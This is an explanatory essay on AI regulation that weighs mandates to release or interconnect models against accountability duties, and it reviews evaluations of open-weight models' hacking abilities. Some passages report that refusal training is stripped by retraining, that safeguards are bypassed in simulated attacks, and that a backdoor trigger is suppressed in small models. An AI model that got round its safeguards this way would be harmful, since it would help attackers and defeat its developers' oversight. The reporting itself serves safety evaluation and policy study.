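# Openness and Interoperability Mandates versus Accountability Duties in AI Regulation

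## Two ways to regulate powerful AI developers

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and governments have two broad ways to limit those companies' power and the harm they can do. Openness and interoperability mandates require a developer to publish a model, share data, or let rival products connect to its own. Accountability duties leave the developer in control but make it answer for how it uses that control, through risk assessments, incident reports, audits and penalties.

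A government can adopt both approaches, but they can conflict. A regulator may want a developer to monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which requires the developer to keep control of the model. The developer has to give up that control if the regulator also wants competitors to build on the model.

### What the developer holds

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about late parcels and refunds. The shop pays an AI developer to use its general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, instead of building its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses a similar customer-service chatbot as its example of how AI reaches the public.

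The model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. The developer trains the network by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen datasets, then shapes the model for particular uses. The shop might want a version fine-tuned on transcripts of its past conversations with customers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the resulting file of weights can copy it.

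The shop turns the developer's model into a product for the public by adding a system prompt (standing instructions, such as never to promise a refund), a filter against abusive messages and a link to its order records. A business that does this is called a deployer. It usually reaches the model through an API, an interface between programs. Each customer's question goes to the developer's computers, which send back an answer, and the weights stay on those computers.

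This arrangement lets the developer log the traffic, block certain requests, cut the shop off, or change the model for every customer at once. If the shop could download the weights, it could run the model on its own machines and keep its customers' data in-house, and the developer could no longer cut it off. The shop could also remove the developer's safety rules by retraining the model.

### Degrees of openness

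Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. The table follows the scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
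| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's machines | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it themselves | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also inspect and run the training code, within the licence's limits | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | Use, change and share everything without restriction | Models from the Allen Institute for AI |

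People often use "open source" loosely, even for AI models that release only their weights or less. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term for software, has written one for AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The definition requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data but not the data itself, a concession that people in the field still dispute. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, but the model did not meet the definition. Critics call it "open-washing" when companies advertise openness to regulators and customers while withholding the parts that outsiders would need for real scrutiny.

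Weights matter most for regulation because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, access to them lets someone repurpose a model, although rebuilding it from scratch requires the training code and data. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into layers that include computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts and operating records, and argues that each can be more or less open independently of the rest. A published model that runs only on a few companies' chip clusters is still, in practice, controlled by those companies. A law that simply requires "openness" is therefore indefinite, because it doesn't specify which layers must be open or to what degree.

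### What each design changes

Cennamo and Meyers (2026), in *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets*, define openness as easing restrictions on third parties using, developing and commercialising an asset, or actively helping them do so. An openness mandate makes this a legal requirement. It may order release to the public or only to named recipients, such as researchers or competitors. The think tank CERRE published the paper, and Apple, Google, Qualcomm and the French telecoms regulator Arcep supported the project.

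Interoperability is a narrower concept, meaning that two systems can exchange information and use it. Cennamo and Meyers distinguish vertical from horizontal interoperability. Vertical interoperability connects different levels of a supply chain, as when a phone's operating system lets outside apps use functions that its maker might otherwise have kept for its own apps. The EU's decision on AI assistants in Google's Android system concerns this kind of access. Horizontal interoperability connects services at the same level, so that users of two rival messaging apps can write to each other. In both cases, the regulator must decide which functions to open, to whom, on what technical terms and at what price. Regulators have long made such decisions for telephone networks, and more recently for banking and under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms.

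Openness and interoperability mandates change who can use a system or compete with its owner, but they do not by themselves require anyone to use it carefully. Accountability duties leave access unchanged and require whoever controls the model to test it before release, publish a plan for managing severe risks, report serious incidents, admit auditors, and answer to a regulator or a court for failures. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans of this kind in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most did so voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of this practice by law.

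An openness mandate might give the online shop the right to download the model, and an interoperability mandate might let the shop's chatbot work inside another company's phone or messaging app. Under an accountability duty, the shop would remain a customer with no new rights over the model, but the developer would have to explain its work.

Three other policies are easy to confuse with these. A ban forbids an activity no matter who does it or how carefully. Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. A licence may come with accountability duties, but those duties alone don't require permission. Voluntary openness is a business decision that a company can reverse for its next model. Meta promoted its open Llama models for years, but Nobel and colleagues note that by July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing that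 the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The line between the two approaches is not always clear. Nobel and colleagues point to a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have imposed safety obligations continuing after a model's release. Nobody can enforce safeguards on copies that strangers have already downloaded, so such a duty would have worked much like a ban on open-weight frontier models. Supporters of openness also disagree about whether it should be mandatory or conditional, a tension Smith and colleagues recorded when they brought together participants from several sectors to plan for responsible openness in AI.

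### Doctorow's case against expensive duties

The contrast between the two designs is older than the current AI industry. Its best-known advocate, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, applied it to the large internet platforms. In *Don't just fine Big Tech for abuses*, Doctorow (2018) compared the regulation popular at the time to a constitutional monarchy, in which the public accepts the right of companies such as Google and Facebook to rule and officials place modest limits on them. He developed the point in a 2019 column for *The Economist*. Techdirt's *There Are Lots Of Ways To Punish Big Tech Companies* (2019) lists the laws he had in mind, including the EU's data protection regulation, its Copyright Directive and FOSTA, an American law against online sex trafficking. Doctorow described such measures on his site, Craphound, as rules "that only the very biggest companies can afford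 to comply with".

The fullest version appeared in 2021 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a computing society. No platform can have people review every post, so a law that makes platforms responsible for what users upload forces them to buy automatic filters. YouTube's copyright filter cost $100 million. Doctorow thinks YouTube would have died if the law had required such a filter in 2005, when the company was starting. This kind of duty therefore keeps new companies out while only inconveniencing very large ones.

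Doctorow's next premise is that once a state relies on giant companies to do its policing, it has a reason to keep them giant. His example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. In his telling, the Justice Department was ready to break the company up in 1956, but the Pentagon objected that it needed AT&T intact. The government restricted the company's conduct instead, AT&T flouted the restrictions, and the break-up came only in 1982.

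Doctorow argues that interoperability has the opposite effect. A dominant network is valuable because everyone is already on it, and a rival that can connect to the network shares that advantage. Once outsiders could connect their own equipment to the telephone system, anyone who made an answering machine or a modem could sell it to telephone customers. He concludes that governments should make the giants less central and stop trying to make them behave like good governments.

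He is lukewarm about mandates. He thinks requiring a company to let users move their data or message a rival service should be "the opener, not the end-game", because the company still runs the interface and the mandate can end up limiting what rivals may do. He puts more weight on legal protection for people who connect to a product against its maker's wishes, as sellers of unofficial printer ink do. In an earlier version for the EFF, a digital-rights group, he called this "adversarial interoperability" and said it contributed at least as much to the communications revolution as the rules that forced phone companies to interconnect. He opposes the costly duty to police other people, but he accepts some other duties and wants a national privacy law under which users can sue.

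Others have since applied this reasoning to AI. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* treats data and computing power as chokepoints and argues that AI needs the same non-discriminatory access to essential inputs that the open internet had.

### The 2023 exchange over frontier models

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the most influential early statement of the accountability design for AI. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covers frontier models, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

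They base their argument on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to get more out of a model. Second, safeguards on a model in use can fail because people keep finding ways around them. Third, models can spread beyond the people they were meant for. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Since running a model costs far less than training one, many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build one.

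If this is right, rules for particular uses, such as medicine or policing, come too late, and the law has to apply to developers earlier. Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks: safety standards; registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing; and means of enforcement. The standards would include risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules based on the assessed risk, and continued monitoring. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to fines to licences for deploying, or even developing, a model. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and say that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

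They write that open release "can be an important public good", but that it may be prudent to withhold potentially dangerous abilities until safe deployment is feasible. They also concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and say those who design it should actively work against this.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the concession did not go nearly far enough. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a critical review of the paper. Howard's first premise is that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He argues that a regulator that insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model and allow only a narrow service built on top of it. But people with the full model can retrain it, study its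 internals and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone confined to the service.

Howard then argues that under licensing, full access would go to the licensed companies, governments, anyone able to spend the roughly $100 million he thought a leading model cost at the time, and thieves. A licensing board would decide who else could get it, and incumbents would try to capture the board. He argues that if AI progress stalls, the rules will be mostly unnecessary and do modest damage, but if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the rules will leave it under the control of a few organisations that could become more powerful than any state.

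Howard concludes that the law should regulate the use of models but not their development. He favours liability for people who cause harm, disclosure of how models were built, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He wants the law to let developers publish without requiring them to, and wants society to support those who do.

Both sides accept that models are easy to copy. Anderljung and colleagues infer that developers must tightly control them from the start. Howard infers that determined people will get around these controls, which will therefore restrict only those who obey the law.

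### What a comparison has to settle

Much of the disagreement comes from people worrying about different harms. Doctorow is worried about monopoly, while Anderljung and colleagues are worried about catastrophe. Ordering a company to open its phone's functions to rival assistants does not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen, and requiring developers to report incidents does not give the online shop a second supplier. A measure therefore has to be judged against the harm it is meant to address.

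These policies also differ in whose power they reduce and who gains the power the developer loses. Publishing a model's weights takes power from the developer and gives some of it to everyone with the hardware to run the model, including criminals. An interoperability order gives power to particular competitors, and licensing gives a good deal of it to the state.

Costs also fall unevenly. Doctorow's objection depends on a duty costing a small firm about as much as a large one. A law can partly avoid this by exempting small firms or, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest for licensing, subsidising them. Under an openness mandate, the developer may lose some of the return on its investment, and if someone misuses a published model, the victims bear the losses.

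The final consideration is whether a measure can be undone if it turns out badly. Nobody can recall published weights, because copies remain on other people's machines even if a hosting site deletes its own. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty or a licensing law, but Howard doubts that this is so simple in practice because, as with leaded petrol, a bad rule can take decades to remove once somebody profits from it.

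## Laws that would require developers to release their models

No country or state compels a private developer of frontier models to publish its weights, though some proposals would. The closest rules in force either require developers to describe their training data or attach conditions to public money. Lawmakers who adopted such a proposal would have to decide which developers it covers, what they must hand over, to whom, and when.

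### What the developer would hand over

Each part of an AI system lets a recipient do something different.

| Component | What a recipient can do with it | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the code that runs them | Run the model, retrain it, study its internals | The means to rebuild the model from scratch |
| Training code | Follow the developer's method | The same model, without the data and chips |
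| Training data | Look for private, biased or copyrighted material; train another model | A working model |
| Documentation | Learn the model's design, intended uses and known limits | A way to check what the developer wrote |
| Evaluation results | Compare models and question the developer's safety claims | A way to repeat the tests, without access to the model |

A law that requires developers to release only "weights" would let them comply by releasing a file that is hard to use. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* lists other things an exact rerun may depend on, including the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), the software and hardware that run the model, and the settings that control how random its answers are.

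Companies also publish weights more often than any other part of a model. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten leading models and found that six had public weights. Only one of those six, Nvidia's Nemotron-4, came with its training code and some of its data. A mandate limited to weights would make closed developers release theirs, but it would not give outsiders the code and data they usually lack.

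The law also needs to define release. A draft statute by Dean Ball lists distribution on a device as a separate mode. This case is hard to classify, because a company that installs a model on every phone it sells has in a sense given the public the weights, but not in a form that is easy to copy and adapt.

### Recipients, timing and triggers

If a law requires developers to release a model to everyone, it is easy to verify that they have complied, but the release can't be undone. A law could instead require release only to named researchers or competitors. This keeps some control over the model, but somebody has to choose the recipients and prevent leaks, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA suggests that preventing them is difficult.

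Rivals gain the most if a developer must release its model on launch day, but the developer also loses the most. A delay reduces the developer's loss, but the model quickly becomes less valuable to others. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap stays near that size, a model released two years after launch will offer businesses little that they cannot already download.

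Researchers might still want a release requirement. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* warns that companies can alter or retire the models on which a scientific result depends, making the result hard to reproduce. Requiring developers to publish a model when they withdraw it from the market would address this at little commercial cost. The law would also need a rule to stop developers from avoiding this duty by keeping a model nominally available, such as by selling it at a prohibitively high price.

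The trigger for a release requirement should depend on the law's purpose. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it would cover a newcomer with one large model and no customers. Market power is closer to Doctorow's concern, but a regulator would have to prove it, and scholars disagree about whether that is possible. Barnett (2026) sees little basis so far for antitrust intervention in generative AI, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find parts of the industry stable enough to regulate and expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust suits. But they don't think open-source development can fully replace other kinds of competition.

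### Two proposals for compulsory release

The broadest proposal, in Jake Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026), would require a company that offers an AI model to the public to release it as open weights. Models for internal use and research would be exempt. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of its Fable model on the day it launched. Gold, an engineer, was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who earlier that day, 12 September 2026, had committed his company to embedded outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

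Gold argues that frontier companies help write every accountability rule, because few others understand the technical details, and that the rules then accumulate until only those companies can afford to comply. He expects his proposed law to slow frontier development instead. He doesn't explain how, but presumably a company that must give away each model has less reason to spend heavily on the next.

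He also says there is "nothing in it to game or dodge", which I would expect a competent lawyer to dispute.

Because the rule exempts internal models, a developer could avoid it by keeping its best model in-house and selling only the software or research the model produces, or by licensing the model privately to a few large customers. The strongest systems would then be further from public view than they are now. The rule also has no size threshold, so it would cover a start-up's first chatbot as well as OpenAI's latest model.

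Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Martian, propose a narrower and more detailed requirement in *Position*. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" of it, with between 0.5% and 5% as many weights. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then distil the large model into it, teaching it to imitate the large model's outputs. The developer would have one to three months after launch to publish the analog's weights, a description of the model and its data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Penalties would include fines and temporary bans on new releases.

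The analog is meant for safety research, so the proposal depends on findings from small models carrying over to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion weights and found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the resulting behaviour. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another team moved adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas under the mandate it would be 20 to 200 times the size.

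The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. But they acknowledge that, with the data held constant, training cost should rise in proportion to a model's size, so an analog within their size limits would take 0.5% to 5% of the original's training computation. They answer that the analog can share data preparation and other infrastructure with the main run, but it would still need that computation. Even so, a few per cent more computation is a modest burden compared with giving away the whole model.

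Most companies and think tanks that defend the right to publish open weights do not ask the state to require it, so their position stops well short of either proposal. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 2026 letter that Microsoft coordinated and 235 companies signed, and interprets it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) praises the control that open weights give customers but concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) argues that developers should choose for themselves. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, favour transparency requirements and incentives to make models interoperable.

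### Public money as the condition

A government can more easily justify requiring release when it has paid for the work. Switzerland's law on electronic government, in force since 2024, requires federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission, unless third-party rights or security reasons prevent it. The law places no duty on private AI developers.

The Swiss model Apertus shows how much a public project can release. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre published it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They released the weights, training code and data preparation scripts under a licence that permits commercial use. They also excluded from the training data material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including some collected before the owners opted out. The institutions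 did all this voluntarily, and they had a public supercomputer to use.

Governments could extend the principle through grants and purchasing. Nobel and colleagues note that a public contract can set different terms for different layers of a system, such as requiring open documentation and interfaces while letting the model stay proprietary. These conditions bind only developers that accept the money, and a frontier developer with large private revenues can decline a grant that requires it to publish its main product.

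### Public summaries of training data

California's AB 2013 binds private developers, but it requires them to disclose far less than a model. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings might learn the source of a dataset and when the company collected it, as Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may never find out whether her drawing was used.

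The EU's AI Act has a similar duty for general-purpose models. The European Commission's template for the required summary, published in July 2025, asks developers to name their main data collections and list the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer. A newspaper has a fair chance of finding its website in the summary, which doesn't identify individual articles.

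Attempts to go further have met resistance. California's AB 412, which would have made developers document the copyrighted works they used, stalled in July 2025. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) welcomed the delay on behalf of the EFF, which considered the bill a threat to small developers. In Congress, a bipartisan bill from March 2026 would require the companies that build the largest models to disclose information about training publicly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

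Even California's modest requirement that developers summarize their training data drew a lawsuit from xAI in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's view that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but that xAI had described its own datasets too generally to show that this was true of them. Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which didn't help xAI. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

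### Disclosure after an antitrust case

Courts and competition authorities have sometimes forced dominant companies to share technology. The 1956 settlement with AT&T, which Doctorow treats as a failure, also required the company to license its existing patents without charge. A 2020 study by the economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications. It found no effect within the industry, where the patents were of little use because AT&T could still keep competitors from reaching customers.

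In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of server software the specifications their products needed to work with Windows, but not the Windows source code. An EU court upheld the decision in 2007 after finding that it met demanding conditions. The information was indispensable, and withholding it threatened to eliminate effective competition, kept new products from consumers, and had no objective justification.

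Under those conditions, an order to release an AI model's weights would be hard to obtain. A competitor can build on a published model that is only months behind, so one company's weights are rarely indispensable. An order to share interface information is more likely. Antitrust cases also take so long that the model in dispute may be obsolete before an order comes.

### Legal obstacles

**Trade secrets and compensation.** Model weights are valuable partly because they are secret, and publishing them ends that secrecy permanently. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given a regulator test data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it under a promise of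 confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted it in return for permission to sell a product, knowing the agency might publish it.

A careful drafter would therefore cover only models launched after the law takes effect, so that developers know the terms beforehand. AB 2013 also covers systems released before its enactment, which Mondaq calls a possible weakness. Even advance notice might not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that ordinary raisin sales are not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for a grower's property, and a judge might view selling access to a chatbot the same way. The state could instead pay for the model, require its release only after it has lost most of its commercial value, or require only confidential access for a regulator.

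**Copyright.** A developer cannot give the public rights that it doesn't own. Its training data may include millions of books, articles and pictures belonging to other people, so an order to publish the data could require it to infringe their copyright. A law can avoid this by requiring only a description of the data, as California and the EU do. Releasing weights raises the same problem to a lesser extent, because users can sometimes extract near-copies of training material from a model. Nobel and colleagues add that disclosure shows copyright owners whom to sue, which discourages openness among small projects that cannot afford a lawsuit. A law could protect developers from some claims in return for disclosure, but copyright owners would lose those claims. It would also have to specify a licence for the weights, since permission to download them doesn't necessarily include permission to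 use them commercially.

A law requiring developers to publish their model weights could conflict with export controls, because publishing weights online makes them available in every country. A January 2025 American rule restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones, and the government announced that May that it would withdraw the rule. The conflict would arise if Congress or a later administration restricted published weights as well. Limiting release to researchers in the United States would not fully solve the problem, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. The mandate would need to specify which law prevails and who may suspend a release on security grounds, including the risk of misuse.

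**Free speech.** xAI also argues that AB 2013 unconstitutionally compels its speech. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the suit is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments, even though the law is modest. American courts have treated source code as protected speech in some cases, and scholars disagree about whether model weights qualify. If they do, the argument against banning developers from releasing their weights may also help a developer challenge a law that requires release.

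### Why weights alone do not bring independence

Suppose a mandate overcomes these obstacles and the online shop can download a leading model such as DeepSeek R1. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A common type of data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the shop would need at least nine just to load the model.

Most shops would rent the hardware instead. Several companies host open models, so a shop could change supplier without changing its model, which would give it more bargaining power. But it would depend on a cloud company, and the weights would not help it much in training a successor once the model was outdated.

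David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that an AI system can be called open without any change in who has power over it. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and adapt a model. But a few large companies control most of the computing power needed to build and run the biggest systems, and these companies also have advantages in data, paid labour and the software that developers use. They can benefit from openness too. Outsiders who build with a company's free tools do unpaid work that fits its products, and the company can cite its openness when it asks for lighter regulation.

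A developer can release a model and still restrict its use through the licence. Meta let people download Llama but prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. A release mandate that did not specify licence terms would leave developers free to impose similar restrictions.

Release still has value despite this critique. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, accepts much of the critique but argues that even partly open models reduce costs and help firms outside the leading group acquire skills. Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, said that a truly open model removes "a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). Both points are compatible with Widder, Whittaker and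 West's, because a start-up that rents chips to adapt a free model avoids the cost of training one but still pays the cloud company every month.

The largest direct gains from a release mandate would go to organisations that already have chips or can afford to rent many of them, such as rival developers, cloud companies and well-equipped universities. A government that also wants smaller firms to benefit would have to provide computing power or regulate the terms on which cloud companies sell it.

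## Safety risks of releasing model weights

Published weights also help anyone who wants to misuse the model. The danger depends on what the model can do and what people could already do without it. In OpenAI's own tests, its 2025 open model added little danger, but open models became much better at hacking in 2026. A mandate would add to the risk by forcing developers to publish models they now hold back.

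### What a developer gives up

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to help break into a hospital's network. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and a separate program called a classifier scans the conversation for signs of an attack. If the attacker gets past both, the developer may still notice the activity in its logs, close the account and strengthen the classifier. If the model proves far better at hacking than the developer believed, the developer can withdraw it.

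According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, releasing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. The released model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training easily. Publishing a safer version later doesn't help much, because people can keep using the copies they already downloaded.

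The hardware needed to run the largest open models restores a little control over their use. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the newsletter Interconnects, about four times as many as DeepSeek R1. Most users will therefore go through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban customers much as a developer can. But an attacker can look for a host that monitors poorly, or rent chips and run the model privately. Smaller models also catch up. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

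### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing tools, such as search engines, older open models and closed models. Publishing a model that can break into a hospital's network adds almost no risk if an older open model can already do so, but it adds a great deal if the only existing tool that can is a closed model whose developer reliably blocks such requests.

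The comparison therefore has to include safeguards as well as ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published the test and competes with Z.ai, but government evaluators had found similar weaknesses in Z.ai's previous model.

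The price of running a model also affects the risk. In one simulated attack, UK AISI put the cost of a full run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts.

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, and evaluators can watch it try on a test network. A biological attack still requires a person to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and evaluators can test only proxies, such as whether a model spots an error in a laboratory procedure. Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, but a single successful one could kill a very large number of people.

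### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI measured marginal risk in detail before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that testing only the released version would miss the main danger, because attackers can retrain the model. They therefore built the most dangerous versions they could, first removing the larger model's refusals and then training it further in biology or hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

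The retrained gpt-oss had a refusal rate of nearly zero and kept its general abilities. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

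Training gpt-oss on 264 exercises from hacking competitions raised its score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3 on every test. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

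OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and the company released it. Their comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because they did not retrain those models in the same way. On the other hand, an attacker with better data or tools might have got more capability out of gpt-oss than they did.

They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of releases can reach a dangerous level of risk even if each adds only a little to the one before and none looks reckless by itself. Developers therefore need to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

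### Chinese open models in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested several Chinese open models. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. It seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models, but CAISI adds that users who run the model themselves can get around any such safeguards.

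In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, one of which used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

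The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times.

The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. The comparison also overstates how useful the closed models would be to criminals, because the evaluators switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would face. The security company Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it could run itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

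Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai has since published the weights. Its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier that its Claude Mythos Preview model could do. They also cite CAISI's judgment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model at hacking.

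Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI tested this delay in Firefox. In a controlled test, they gave GLM-5.3 fixes at this stage, and the model worked backwards from them to build exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would have needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and each is exposed until the update arrives.

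OpenAI's reassuring 2025 result on hacking therefore no longer applies to the best open models. The evidence on biology has changed less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive questions, but this doesn't show how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

### How far open models are behind

Defenders can use the time between a closed model's launch and the arrival of an open model that matches it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to a similar model.

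*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability, dated 3 December 2026. It takes an open model's score on a broad index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on its release in November and 93 days behind by 3 December, since no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months.

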